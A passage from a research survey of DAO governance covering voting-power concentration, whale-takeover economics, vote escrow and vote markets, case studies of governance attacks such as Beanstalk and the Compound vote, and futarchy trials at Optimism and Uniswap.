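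The most recent figures come from Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*. They started with all 7,864 organisations listed on the voting website Tally and kept the 54 that had made proposals and had a token they could reliably match to market prices. This excludes DAOs that vote only on Snapshot, along with thousands of tests and small projects. Data on delegates, from 5 October 2026, were available for 52 of the 54:

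| Share of delegated votes | Median |
|---|---|
| Largest delegate | 42% |
| Five largest | 89% |
| Ten largest | 98% |

In the median DAO, two delegates held at least half the delegated votes. Turnout on recent proposals was 4.3 per cent of all tokens, and the number of voters equalled 3.2 per cent of the number of registered delegates.

Madhwal and colleagues also calculated how many of the largest delegates it would take to meet each DAO's quorum. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where they could calculate this, one was enough. In another 11, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes together, so no proposal could pass until holders delegated more.

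A delegate who can meet the quorum alone doesn't necessarily control the DAO. Her power also depends on how often the other delegates vote, which a comparison of her tokens with the quorum leaves out. Suppose holders have delegated 100,000 tokens, the largest delegate has 42,000 and the quorum is 40,000. She loses by 58,000 to 42,000 if all the other delegates vote against her. If delegates with only half of the other tokens vote, she wins by at least 42,000 to 29,000.

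A delegate with a lot of voting power may rarely vote, or may represent hundreds of small holders who would delegate to someone else if she abused their trust. But the figures could understate concentration, because one person can control several of the delegate accounts. Madhwal and colleagues warn that the figures measure delegates' voting power and aren't evidence of coordination or capture.

DAOs differ greatly in whom their delegates represent. Feichtinger and colleagues define a community delegate as one who gets less than half of her votes from any single holder. Community delegates had 56 per cent of the votes at ENS and 44 per cent at Gitcoin, which also made people delegate when they claimed their tokens. These delegates had 6 per cent at Uniswap and almost none at Compound. Most delegated votes at those two DAOs therefore belonged to delegates who mainly represented one large holder,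 often themselves.

Austgen and colleagues argued that delegation could in theory make a DAO more decentralised, but in practice it usually leaves concentration unchanged or increases it. Pahari and colleagues compared the ten largest delegates with the ten largest direct voters. The delegates' combined share was more than 5 percentage points larger in a fifth of the DAOs, and 19.5 points larger at Gitcoin. The difference was negligible in about 40 per cent of the DAOs that allow delegation. 0x was the only DAO where delegation went with lower concentration. It is also the only one that lets a holder divide her votes among several delegates, though one case isn't enough to establish that this rule is the reason.

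### When a large holder gains by harming the DAO

Concentrated voting power need not be harmful, since a holder with many tokens loses heavily if the DAO declines. Han and colleagues model the conditions under which a whale would harm the DAO anyway. The whale can propose something that benefits him privately but makes every token less valuable. Everyone else opposes it, so he has to buy enough tokens to win. He goes ahead if

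private benefit > θ × V × s + C

where *V* is the value of all the tokens, *θ* is the fraction of it that the proposal destroys, *s* is the share of tokens he starts with, and *C* is the extra trading cost of gaining control. The cost per token rises with the number he buys.

Suppose the imaginary DAO's tokens are worth $2 million and the proposal would destroy a quarter of that. Buying 200,000 tokens costs the whale an extra 25 cents each, and buying 400,000 costs an extra 50 cents each. If he needs half of all the tokens, and we ignore the cost of selling them afterwards, his calculation is as follows:

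| Whale's starting share | Loss on those tokens | Cost of reaching half | Private benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 30% | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 70% | $350,000 | $0 | $350,000 |

A whale with an intermediate share poses the most danger to the DAO, because a smaller holder finds control too expensive and a larger one would bear too much of the damage.

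In the model, a more valuable DAO is safer because the whale has more to lose. A token that is hard to trade also protects the DAO, because buying control costs more. If the whale has to keep his tokens for some time after the vote, he has less time to sell them and gets a worse price. Safety can also reinforce itself, because people join a DAO they expect to be well run, which raises its value and gives the whale more reason to behave.

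Real DAOs may be less safe than the example suggests, because a low quorum can let a whale win with far fewer than half the tokens. With a 4 per cent quorum and no opposition, a whale who already holds 4 per cent of the tokens needs a private benefit of only $20,000.

Private benefits of this kind exist. Messias and colleagues describe how Alameda Research, a trading firm linked to the failed exchange FTX, initiated three proposals on Compound, one of which eventually took effect. That proposal aimed to let users borrow against WBTC, a token that represents bitcoin on Ethereum. Alameda was one of the largest issuers of WBTC and had borrowed heavily, so it may well have gained from the change, though other Compound users did not necessarily lose.

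### Concentration and growth in 570 DAOs

Han and colleagues tested the model on their Snapshot data. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the voters' shares. It is 1 if one person casts all the votes and 0.01 if 100 people cast equal numbers. The average was 0.32, about what three equal voters would give. They measured success by the weekly growth in deposits, the dollar value of the assets people had placed in the DAO's service.

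Deposits tended to grow more slowly after a week with more concentrated voting. Han and colleagues report that weekly growth was 3.9 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation (0.27) increase in the index. This is a large effect in a sample where deposits shrank by an average of 0.9 per cent a week.

However, the 3.9-point figure uses only the linear term of a curved relationship. The estimated effect weakens as concentration rises and disappears at an index of 0.67, as the model's hump shape would suggest. When the curvature is included, a DAO whose index rises from the average of 0.32 to 0.59 grows about 1.2 points less per week.

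It is harder to establish whether concentration causes the slower growth. The comparison is between different weeks in the same DAO, so permanent differences between DAOs can't explain the link. But the index counts votes cast, not tokens owned, so a DAO's decline could also cause the concentration. If small holders stop voting because a DAO is failing, the index rises even if nobody has bought a token, while deposits keep falling.

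To better assess whether concentration affects growth, Han and colleagues used airdrops, which 138 of the DAOs made during the period. The concentration index fell by about 0.07 after an airdrop. When they used only the concentration predicted by airdrops and a few other factors, they again found that growth first fell and then rose with concentration, but the turning point was about 0.17. If the predicted index is on the same scale as the original, this is below the average, and more concentration would go with faster growth in many DAOs. An airdrop can also attract users and deposits directly, regardless of its effect on voting.

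The model's other predictions held reasonably well. Concentration was associated with a smaller loss of growth in larger DAOs than in smaller ones. Growth was faster when tokens were harder to trade, but only in weeks when the three largest voters cast less than half the votes. Those weeks made up only about a fifth of the ones Han and colleagues could use for this test. In the rest, the largest voters may already have had control, so a high cost of buying more tokens would not have restrained them.

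Madhwal and colleagues found that DAOs in their sample with more delegates and token holders had tokens with a higher total value, but the concentration of votes made no detectable difference. With only 28 DAOs in that comparison, they could have missed a moderate effect. They also measured the tokens' value at one time, while the other study measured weekly growth in deposits, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

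### Vote escrow and paying people to take part

Vote escrow is meant to make large holders patient. The exchange Curve introduced the best-known version in 2020. Holders of Curve's token lock their tokens for up to four years, and a longer lock gives them more votes and a larger share of the exchange's income. Votes are proportional to the length of the lock, so 1,000 tokens locked for four years carry as many votes as 4,000 locked for one. The votes decline as the end of the lock approaches, so holders have to renew it to keep their influence.

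Han and colleagues found that deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in DAOs that based votes on staked tokens, including those that used vote escrow. The difference was 8.4 to 9.0 points when they compared each of these DAOs with a similar one that didn't use staking.

These numbers are too large to be a lasting effect of better voting, because if one DAO grew 5.6 per cent a week faster than another, its relative size would increase about 17-fold in a year. DAOs choose when to introduce staking, and may do so together with new rewards or when business is already good. Locked tokens can also count as deposits, which would raise the figure automatically, and comparing the DAO with a similar one doesn't remove that problem. Locked tokens can't explain why the number of users also grew 3.5 to 5.7 points faster, but the timing of staking's introduction could.

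Locking seems to deter people from attacking a DAO by buying tokens for a vote. Pahari and colleagues report that none of the DAOs in their sample that use staking had suffered such an attack. But many holders avoid the wait by handing their tokens to an intermediary such as Convex, which locks them for the maximum time, keeps renewing the lock, and passes on the income minus a fee. Holders get a substitute token that they can sell at any time, though often at a large discount to the original. The intermediary gets the votes, so Convex has 53 per cent of the votes at Curve, StakeDAO has 57 per cent at Angle, and Aura has 65 per cent at Balancer.

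Curve's designers had combined income, a lock-up period and a vote in one token. Many holders wanted only the income. They responded to the reward as rational agents should, which concentrated voting further in an intermediary whose interests may differ from Curve's. The popularity of these intermediaries is good evidence that many holders value their votes very little, since they give them up permanently and pay a fee as well.

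Paying delegates directly raises a similar problem. Madhwal and colleagues note that pay can make delegates' work more continuous and professional, but that a poor scheme may entrench existing delegates or reward activity that is easy to measure. For example, if a DAO pays $500 a month for voting on 27 of its 30 proposals, a delegate who reads none of them earns as much as one who spends 15 hours reading. None of these datasets compares paid delegates with unpaid ones, so they can't show which effect is more common. Pay is almost bound to increase attendance, so a useful study would test whether paid delegates detect more bad proposals.

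### Trading around proposals

A delegate who can nearly decide a vote alone knows the likely result before anyone else, and can buy or sell tokens first. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cong and co-authors that documents abnormal trading around governance proposals, often by insiders. These traders' profit on the token is an outside payoff that doesn't depend on whether the proposal is good. Unusual trading before a vote ends doesn't by itself prove inside knowledge, because forum discussions and votes are often public and a careful outsider can also predict the result.

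Token prices can also show whether investors welcome a DAO's decisions, but most results are predictable, so the price may have adjusted long before the vote. Lo Monaco, Momtaz and Vismara (2025), in *Distributed governance and value creation in decentralized autonomous organizations*, therefore concentrated on close votes. A proposal that passes with 51 per cent support and one that fails with 49 per cent may be alike in everything except the result, so a difference in how token prices move afterwards is probably due to the decision.

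One study covered 26,363 proposals from 457 DAOs on the platforms Aragon and DAOhaus, from August 2020 to March 2024. Narrowly passing a proposal raised the token's return that day by 4.7 per cent compared with narrowly rejecting it. The effect was about 2.2 points larger when the number of voters was one standard deviation (107 votes) higher, and it was also larger in DAOs with more evenly distributed tokens.

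This is the strongest causal design among these studies, but close votes were rare. The median proposal had 100 per cent support and only four votes. With so few voters, one large holder can often choose which side of the 50 per cent line a proposal falls on, and the result is then not close to random, as the design assumes. Lo Monaco and colleagues tested for an unusual cluster of results just above 50 per cent and found none. Their estimate was less statistically significant when they fitted different curves to the data, but they found a similar effect, 4.3 per cent, using only proposals within five percentage points of the line.

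The causal argument also covers only the effect of passing a proposal. Turnout and the distribution of tokens did not vary by chance, so the link between more voters and a larger effect is a correlation. DAOs with more voters may have had better proposals, or tokens whose prices respond faster to news.

If the estimated gain of 4.7 per cent is right, DAOs were narrowly rejecting proposals that investors would have welcomed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters try to maximise the value of their tokens, because such voters would approve anything that raises the price, and borderline proposals would be worth roughly nothing. Some voters may have misjudged the rejected proposals, or wanted something other than a higher price.

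The gain doesn't extend to proposals in general. Madhwal and colleagues tracked token prices from five days before to five days after the end of 1,806 votes in 35 DAOs. On average, the tokens lost 1.9 per cent relative to Bitcoin over those 11 days, and 1.7 per cent relative to the same DAOs' performance at other times. The evidence for a fall weakened once they allowed for overlap between votes and for movements that affected many tokens at once. The outcomes of most of these votes were probably clear in advance, so prices could have reacted weeks earlier, when someone first posted the idea on a forum.

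## Reported cases: treasury takeovers, markets for votes and disputed outcomes

Averages over hundreds of DAOs can hide the few votes from which somebody could make a very large profit. Those votes are a good test of whether outside payoffs matter, because the sums are too large to overlook. They are weaker evidence about ordinary members, because one capable person could take a treasury with weak rules even if everybody else is honest.

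### Treasuries taken by vote

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value, let a two-thirds majority pass an emergency proposal and carry it out immediately. On 17 April 2022, an attacker gained that majority with a flash loan of about $1 billion and passed a proposal they had described as a donation to Ukraine. A flash loan is one which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the network cancels the whole transaction, so lenders don't ask for collateral. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 incidents at DAOs, puts the attacker's profit at about $76 million and the total damage at about $182 million.

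DAOstack's white paper describes a buyer who needed $60 million and had to accept that his tokens would become worthless. Beanstalk's attacker used a flash loan, which required hardly any capital and was repaid before a fall in prices could cost the attacker anything. OpenZeppelin's contracts prevent this kind of attack by recording each account's tokens before voting opens, since a flash loan can't last that long.

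In 2023, an attacker exploited inattention at Synthetify, a DAO that had been inactive since December 2022. The attacker bought enough tokens to submit proposals and to hold more than the three biggest holders. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months, and nobody else voted on any of them. A later proposal contained code that handed over the DAO's assets. It passed unopposed after the usual seven days, and the DAO lost about $230,000.

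The attacker behaved much as the theory predicts, first paying a little to learn how likely members were to notice and then attempting the theft. It is harder to tell whether the members did too. A holder with 1 per cent of the tokens had about $2,300 at stake, and glancing at the proposals for five minutes a week would have cost her about $15 over the two months. But she couldn't have outvoted the attacker on her own, and she may have given up on the project long before.

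Inattention better explains the takeover of Build Finance in February 2022. Its members defeated a first attempt after a warning on their chat channel, but missed a second proposal submitted the next day, when they had just as much to lose. The attacker made about $470,000.

### The disputed vote at Compound

The 2024 vote at the lending service Compound is harder to call a theft. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a large investor known as Humpy, asked the DAO to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens into an investment scheme the group controlled. The tokens were worth about $24 million, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). The group said the scheme would earn a return for COMP holders.

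The voting record of Compound's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) shows that an attempt on 15 July lost by 578,660 votes to 118,530. The group resubmitted the plan on 24 July and won by 682,191 to 633,636. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* reports that only 57 addresses voted.

Pahari and colleagues traced more than 680,000 tokens to the group's accounts. Most had come through exchanges over the previous four months, and the group had borrowed about 118,000 from Compound itself. Members on the DAO's forum thought the group had around 325,000. Supporters cast 82 per cent of their votes in the last 34 minutes. Until then the plan had about 118,600 votes, almost exactly as many as in the failed attempt.

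Pahari and colleagues suggest that opponents had become complacent, and state that fewer votes were cast against the plan at each of its three attempts. In fact, the opposition grew by about 55,000 votes between the second and third. Opponents did vote, but they lost to a reserve of votes they couldn't see. DAOstack's quiet ending period would have given them at least two more days to find the 48,555 votes they lacked. They could probably have found them, because Compound's delegates had used an average of only 22 per cent of their votes in the five ballots before April 2024.

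The plan was a reasonable gamble for the group. Its tokens were worth about $33 million, so a 10 per cent fall in price would have cost it $3.3 million, while success would have given it control of $24 million. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* cites estimates that the grant would also have given Humpy enough COMP to influence later votes. If the group could have voted with the new tokens, it would have had nearly 1.2 million votes, almost twice the number cast against it in the vote it had just won.

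The group instead agreed to cancel the plan in return for a product that would pay COMP holders for staking their tokens. Compound's record lists the proposal as cancelled. The DAO later gave a designated party the power to veto proposals.

### How many DAOs lack the same safeguards

Pahari and colleagues checked 48 large DAOs, selected in May 2024, for three weaknesses behind the Compound vote: buyers could vote with new tokens immediately, nothing stopped a late rush of votes, and nobody could veto the result. Only Lido, Frax, Origin and Angle had rules against late rushes. Fifteen DAOs had nobody who could veto a proposal or refuse to carry it out. Seven had all three weaknesses: Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex.

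Weak rules don't necessarily make an attack profitable. A proposal at Uniswap needs 40 million votes, and Uniswap's treasury contains only its own token, which would lose value as a thief tried to sell it. The seven DAOs named are those where an attack would be possible if it were profitable.

The same researchers classify ten of the incidents in Feichtinger and colleagues' survey as attempts to win a vote by acquiring tokens. They report that five failed, and that in each of these a trusted party could have vetoed the proposal or refused to carry it out. The other five succeeded, including one at Yuan Finance that went unnoticed by the people who had the power to cancel it.

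One incident in the survey doesn't fit this account. Indexed Finance had no veto in November 2023, when an attacker bought tokens and proposed to take its remaining assets. A founder called for help, and members narrowly outvoted the attacker. They then began voting on a proposal to make the assets permanently inaccessible to everyone. A second attacker arrived the next day with enough tokens to outvote the members, but too late to vote on their proposal.

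Each side could now leave the other with nothing. They negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew for about $10,000. Both sides preferred this to the members destroying the treasury, which would have left the attacker with nothing. They were responding to incentives that no designer had planned.

### Buying votes at Curve

Curve has a regular market in votes. Token holders vote on how to divide new CRV tokens among the pools of money that people trade against. More CRV attracts more deposits to a pool, so a company that depends on the pool has a reason to pay for votes. Many holders have passed their votes to Convex, whose own token holders decide how to use them. The service Votium collects payments from companies and distributes them to people who vote for the companies' pools.

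In *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023) counted $248 million in Votium payments between September 2021 and March 2023. They compared each pool's share of the payments with its share of Convex's votes. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.88 in the first eight rounds and 0.99 in later rounds.

This is close to what the theory predicts for voters who care only about payment. Suppose one pool offers $60,000 and another $40,000, each shared equally among the votes it receives, and a million votes are available. If the votes split evenly, the first pool pays 12 cents per vote and the second 8 cents, so some voters will switch to the first. They stop switching when both pay 10 cents, which happens when the pools have 600,000 and 400,000 votes. Each pool's share of the votes then equals its share of the money.

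Voters could delegate their votes to Votium, which promised to "choose the best incentives on every proposal". Some voters may have favoured a pool because they had money in it, so the correlation between payments and votes doesn't prove that every vote was for sale. Frax, the largest buyer, had Convex votes of its own, and its pools account for most cases where a pool received many more votes than its payments would predict.

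Frax acquired votes in three ways:

| Method | Money committed | Votes obtained | Dollars per 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking CRV at Curve | $0.62 million | 17.3 million | $3.58 |
| Locking Convex's token | $64.7 million | 2.88 billion | $2.25 |
| Paying through Votium | $103.7 million | 6.72 billion (estimate) | $1.54 |

Lloyd and colleagues give $5.10 for the first method, but the totals they report imply $3.58. Buying votes was cheapest on either figure, and it didn't require Frax to lock up any tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of buying votes, because Frax still owned the tokens it had locked and could keep voting with them, but it never got its Votium payments back. We also don't know whether the additional CRV was worth $104 million to Frax.

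The same people voted much less when nobody paid them. About 2,555 addresses voted directly at Curve on how to divide new tokens, but an average of only 24 voted on adding new pools to the system. At Convex, the numbers were 1,124 and 77. The votes on new tokens paid enough to be worth the trouble. Confusion can't explain most of the difference, because many holders evidently knew how to vote and had already locked their tokens.

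### Renting votes at Arbitrum

A service called LobbyFi rents out votes in the DAO of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum more cheaply. Token holders lend LobbyFi their votes, and it sells them as a single bundle, at a fixed price or by auction. In *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, Colebrander and Nave report that when a proposal has a clear beneficiary, LobbyFi generally charges about 1 per cent of the expected gain. At that rate, the imaginary DAO's developers could rent the bundle for $5,000 to help win their $500,000 grant.

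In April 2025, a buyer on LobbyFi paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million ARB tokens in an election to an Arbitrum DAO oversight committee. Buying the tokens would have cost more than $6.5 million, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. A holder who had lent 10,000 tokens, worth about $3,400, would have earned about $5 before LobbyFi took any share.

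The votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, a software developer, who didn't win a seat. Delegates noted in *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, that the purchase lifted him into the top five of twelve candidates, but there were only three seats. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) incorrectly states that he won, and reports that the seat paid 66 ether. If that figure is correct, spending 5 ether would be a good investment for a candidate whose chance of winning rose by more than 8 percentage points, before counting the work involved. However, Schiarizzi said he hadn't asked for the votes, so the buyer's motive is unclear.

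To demonstrate the danger of vote buying, the security firm blockful later bought votes for itself in an election for Arbitrum's Security Council, whose twelve members can make emergency changes and veto the DAO's decisions. One commenter put the price at 1.4 ether. blockful announced the purchase and promised to resign if it won. Delegates who had been holding votes in reserve then used them to push it out of the winning places.

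blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* estimated that a guaranteed seat would cost 30 million ARB, or about $8.5 million. Renting votes was cheap by comparison, but the rented votes weren't enough against delegates who knew about the purchase, which a hostile buyer wouldn't have announced.

### Whether a market in votes can be efficient

Supporters of vote markets argue that people will trade votes whether or not a DAO allows it, and that a public market at least lets members see who is buying. One delegate in *DAO Discussion* compared LobbyFi to Convex and argued that renting out voting power is inherent to such tokens. Another proposed encouraging more buyers and sellers to compete, with the profits going to the DAO. Competition should push the price of votes towards what the decision is worth to the buyers, and holders who don't want to study proposals can earn something from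 votes they would otherwise have wasted.

The objection to vote selling is that a seller keeps the whole bribe but bears only a small part of the damage, as the Ethereum research forum post *Votes as buy orders* points out. Several delegates also worried about legitimacy, since a committee whose seats were bought may have trouble persuading anyone to accept its decisions.

Competition solves the problem only if the people who would lose can afford to bid. Suppose the $500,000 grant is pure waste and the imaginary DAO auctions a decisive block of votes. The developers would pay up to $500,000 for it. The members together would pay up to the same amount to stop them, but the largest holder has 2 per cent of the tokens and stands to lose only $10,000. Unless members pool their money, the developers can win with a bid just above $10,000.

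At Curve, several companies with a lot to gain bid against one another for votes, so the prices are some evidence of which pools they value. But even there, the pool whose owner pays most isn't necessarily the one that would benefit Curve most.

### When one DAO votes in another

A voter in one DAO may itself be a DAO with other interests. Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2026), in *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting*, identified 72 such links among 61 DAOs and related organisations, using records up to October 2023. Convex had the most outside organisations voting in it, with 12, followed by Curve and Balancer with ten each. All three decide who receives newly created tokens. We would expect outsiders seeking money to vote in these DAOs, although the researchers warn that accounts voting there may also have been easier to identify.

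In August 2022, the lending service Liquity received the votes of 100,000 tokens at Aave, another lending service. Nine days later, it proposed listing its own currency on a restricted version of Aave's platform, and voted yes with 17 per cent of the voting power. Liquity had an obvious outside interest in the listing, but 94 per cent of the votes in an earlier, non-binding poll had supported it, so Liquity may have wanted the same outcome as Aave's members.

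In April 2022, a Compound proposal to replace a rewards programme failed by 499,849 votes to 492,678. Blockchain at Berkeley, a university group, cast 50,007 of the votes against. Without them, the proposal would have passed by nearly 43,000 votes. Any two of the group's eleven keyholders could authorise its vote, and there is no public record of how the group decided. Its vote is consistent with either the best judgment in the DAO or a private reason to object.

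### Disputed answers and thin markets

Outside payoffs are also a problem for schemes that pay voters to agree on facts. The betting site Polymarket uses UMA's token holders to settle disputes about who has won a bet. In March 2025, they ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments didn't sign one until 30 April. People had traded about $7 million on the question. Those who had bet that there would be no deal by the end of March lost their money. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its clarification of the question, but refused to refund them.

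Traders blamed a large UMA holder who had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. The penalty for voting with the minority is small compared with what a voter can win on a bet. If voting with the minority costs her $10 and a false answer pays her $1,000, she has a financial reason to support the false answer even if it has only a slim chance of winning. But the size of a holder's vote doesn't show whether the holder had placed a bet. Some voters may have chosen yes because they read the question differently, or because they expected others to vote yes and wanted to be on the winning side.

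MetaDAO, which makes decisions by futarchy, faces a different kind of manipulation. Colebrander and Nave report irregular price spikes in its markets during past decisions and warn that one large trader can easily move the price when few others are trading. An honest trader's large order could also cause a spike.

Pushing up the price to pass a harmful proposal can be profitable unless other traders sell enough tokens at that price. Suppose a proposal would pay Farah $50,000 and reduce the token's value from $2.00 to $1.90. She can make it pass by buying pass-tokens at $2.05, which is 15 cents more than they are worth. If she has to buy 100,000 of them, she loses $15,000 on the trade and makes $35,000 overall. If she has to buy 400,000, she loses $60,000 to the sellers, which is more than the proposal pays her. But the sellers would need tokens worth $760,000. If the proposal fails, MetaDAO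 cancels the trades in pass-tokens, so a failed attempt may cost her little.

### Takeovers that looked profitable and didn't happen

Ampleforth, one of the seven DAOs with all three weaknesses, was an obvious target. On 31 March 2024, its treasury, excluding its own token, was worth about five times as much as all the tokens delegated for voting. Four accounts each held enough tokens to outvote all the delegates combined, according to Feichtinger and colleagues.

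Their figures imply that holders had delegated about 6 per cent of the tokens, and that the treasury's other assets were worth about 29 per cent as much as all the tokens. Someone with 10 per cent of the tokens could therefore have gained almost three times what she would have lost if the token became worthless. Yet the survey records no attempted takeover of Ampleforth. The four holders couldn't be certain of winning, because the others had nearly two days to delegate their own tokens after seeing a proposal. An outsider would have had trouble buying enough tokens on Uniswap, where those for sale came to only 9 per cent of those delegated. These obstacles reduce the expected gain, but a large holder would have needed only about a one-in-three chance of success to break even on average.

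Other majorities could have enriched themselves at a minority's expense. DigixDAO's treasury was worth more than all its tokens, and its holders voted to close the DAO and give everyone an equal amount per token. Yam Finance's tokens traded at 11 cents when each token's share of the treasury was worth 25 cents, and the holders eventually voted to let everyone collect that share. A bare majority that divided the money among its own members could have taken nearly twice as much per token. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no majority that had done this.

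A sense of fairness could explain such restraint, but voters aren't always so restrained. In 2021, someone proposed handing control of the lending service Venus to a new team and promised $29 million in tokens to those who voted in favour. The proposal passed, but Venus's developers stopped the takeover by cancelling the result, which also revealed how much power they had kept.

Named organisations have more to lose than anonymous attackers. Blockful estimates that the exchange Binance holds more than 800 million ARB, which it could use to remove members of Arbitrum's Security Council. Many of the tokens an exchange holds belong to customers, who could sue or take their business elsewhere. Binance probably earns far more from its customers' trust than it could take from a DAO, so long-term self-interest could explain its restraint.

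Reputation deters some people less reliably. In early 2022, Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, allegedly borrowed many of MakerDAO's tokens to influence a vote, then returned them unused after members noticed. Exposure may have embarrassed him, but it also alerted people who could outvote him. Two years earlier, he had bought 30 per cent of the tokens of the social network Steemit and fought its community in public until he gained control.

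The law appears to influence attackers, but how much is uncertain. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg drained the lending service Mango Markets by manipulating the price of its token, then proposed that its DAO let him keep part of the money. His terms included a promise not to pursue legal action, which suggests he took the threat seriously. The DAO rejected his proposal but later accepted a different settlement, and he returned part of the money. US prosecutors charged him anyway. A jury convicted him in 2024, and a judge overturned the verdict in 2025. The unidentified people who attacked Beanstalk and Synthetify presumably knew that attackers who can stay anonymous have less to fear.

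### Why the cases can't give a rate

Feichtinger and colleagues found their 28 incidents by searching papers, news reports and social media and by asking experts. This method would probably miss a successful private bribe or the theft of a few thousand dollars from a forgotten DAO. Some of the 28 weren't attacks. In one, a fault on the voting website Tally recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour, and nobody noticed for almost four months.

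Even a complete list of attacks wouldn't show how often people exploit an opportunity, because nobody has counted the opportunities. Fourteen of the incidents involved someone gaining or using a large block of tokens. That would be an attack on about 1 in 70 profitable targets if there had been 1,000 such DAOs, but more than 1 in 4 if there had been only 50. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to calculate, for each DAO and each week, whether a takeover would have been profitable given the cost of tokens, the risk of failure and any veto, then compare those weeks with the weeks when somebody tried.

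## Laboratory experiments and field trials

In an experiment, the researcher sets the incentives and so knows who had an opportunity to profit and what a rational person would have done with it. Researchers can rarely learn either from blockchain records. However, most experiments involve small sums, and few take place inside a DAO.

### Optimism's futarchy contest

Optimism is a network that processes transactions for Ethereum more cheaply. In early 2025, it let forecasters award five grants of 100,000 OP, its own token. It asked them which projects would gain the most deposits across a family of related blockchains if given a grant. Forecasters bought UP tokens if they thought the current estimate for a project was too low, and DOWN tokens if too high. The five projects with the highest estimates won. Optimism's Grants Council, which normally makes such decisions, separately ranked the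 same 22 projects.

The forecasters bet with play tokens. Newcomers received 50, and people with a record in Optimism's governance received more, to imitate the larger bets that informed traders would make with their own money. If futarchy works as Hanson expects, the forecasts should have been accurate, and the forecasters' projects should have grown more than the council's.

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, and that 88.6 per cent of them had never taken part in Optimism's governance. The organisers excluded 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten of the accounts that signed up. Each new account brought free tokens and another chance at a prize, so it was rational to open many.

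| Forecasters' choice | Forecast increase in deposits | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41 million | Below 10 |

These forecasts total about $239 million. A council member who commented on the findings put the actual increase over the 84 days at about $31 million. Rocket Pool had the highest forecast but ended with no deposits under the contest's definition. Both groups ranked it near the top, apparently because they confused deposits in Rocket Pool's own software with the use of its token elsewhere.

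The forecasters did better at ranking projects than at predicting amounts. Their top five projects gained about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. But most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. The forecasters picked the two projects that grew most and also the worst performer on either list. The lists differed in only three projects each, so one lucky choice could decide the comparison.

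The council member also objected that the council had received little more than a list of names and had left some of its votes blank. The member suggested that choosing projects at random would have made a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to collect applications in its usual way. A contributor to *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* who was preparing the council's budget questioned the contest's measure of success. The council had given Beets a low score because Beets used its OP inefficiently, but the contest counted the project as a success for futarchy.

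A project can also attract deposits without help from the grant. In a follow-up to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, researchers compared projects just above and just below the cutoff, because the fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for each project's earlier growth. The comparison is also flawed because the council gave the same grant to the projects that forecasters had ranked sixth, seventh, eighth and tenth, which were most of those just below the cutoff.

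### Why the forecasts were too high

The prizes gave forecasters a reason to gamble. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), the winner received 3,000 OP, the next two received 2,000 and 1,000, and the 27 after them shared 4,000. The other 400 received nothing. The forecaster in 30th place had made a 60 per cent profit, so someone certain of a 20 per cent profit would have won no prize. If she had instead staked all 50 of her play-money tokens on a bet with a 1-in-10 chance of quadrupling them and a 9-in-10 chance of losing them, she would have lost 60 per cent on average, but the same 1-in-10 chance would have put her in second place and won her 2,000 OP.

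Gambling doesn't explain why the forecasts were too high, because gamblers could equally have bought DOWN tokens. Optimism suggests that traders risked no real money by inflating forecasts, and that some may have traded to win grants for particular projects. It also suspects that the markets' starting liquidity of 50 million play tokens influenced people's guesses. The ten highest forecasts, all between $37 million and $59 million, fit this suspicion.

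These explanations correspond to different failures. Forecasters who stuck close to an arbitrary starting number weren't optimising. Those who pushed up a favoured project were pursuing an outside payoff. Those who didn't research all 22 projects may have been right that a small chance of a prize didn't justify the effort. The published totals can't distinguish these groups, but individual trades might, since only forecasters promoting a favoured project should have bought its UP tokens regardless of price.

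In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation, which funds work related to the Uniswap exchange, ran a forecasting market with real money. Forecasters deposited digital dollars and bet on how much money each of four lending services would attract to Unichain, Uniswap's own blockchain (Geer, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*, 2025). The service with the highest forecast after five days would receive $100,000. Morpho won, and its deposits averaged about $207 million over 30 days, according to Walsh's *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (2025).

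This is weak evidence that the market chose well. Walsh gives no forecast to compare with the result, and lists a separate $250,000 grant for lending incentives at Morpho. Using real money also attracted little trading, only $70,000 in total, although Uniswap Foundation's *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs* had budgeted $100,000 in subsidies to attract traders to this market and a larger one planned to follow it.

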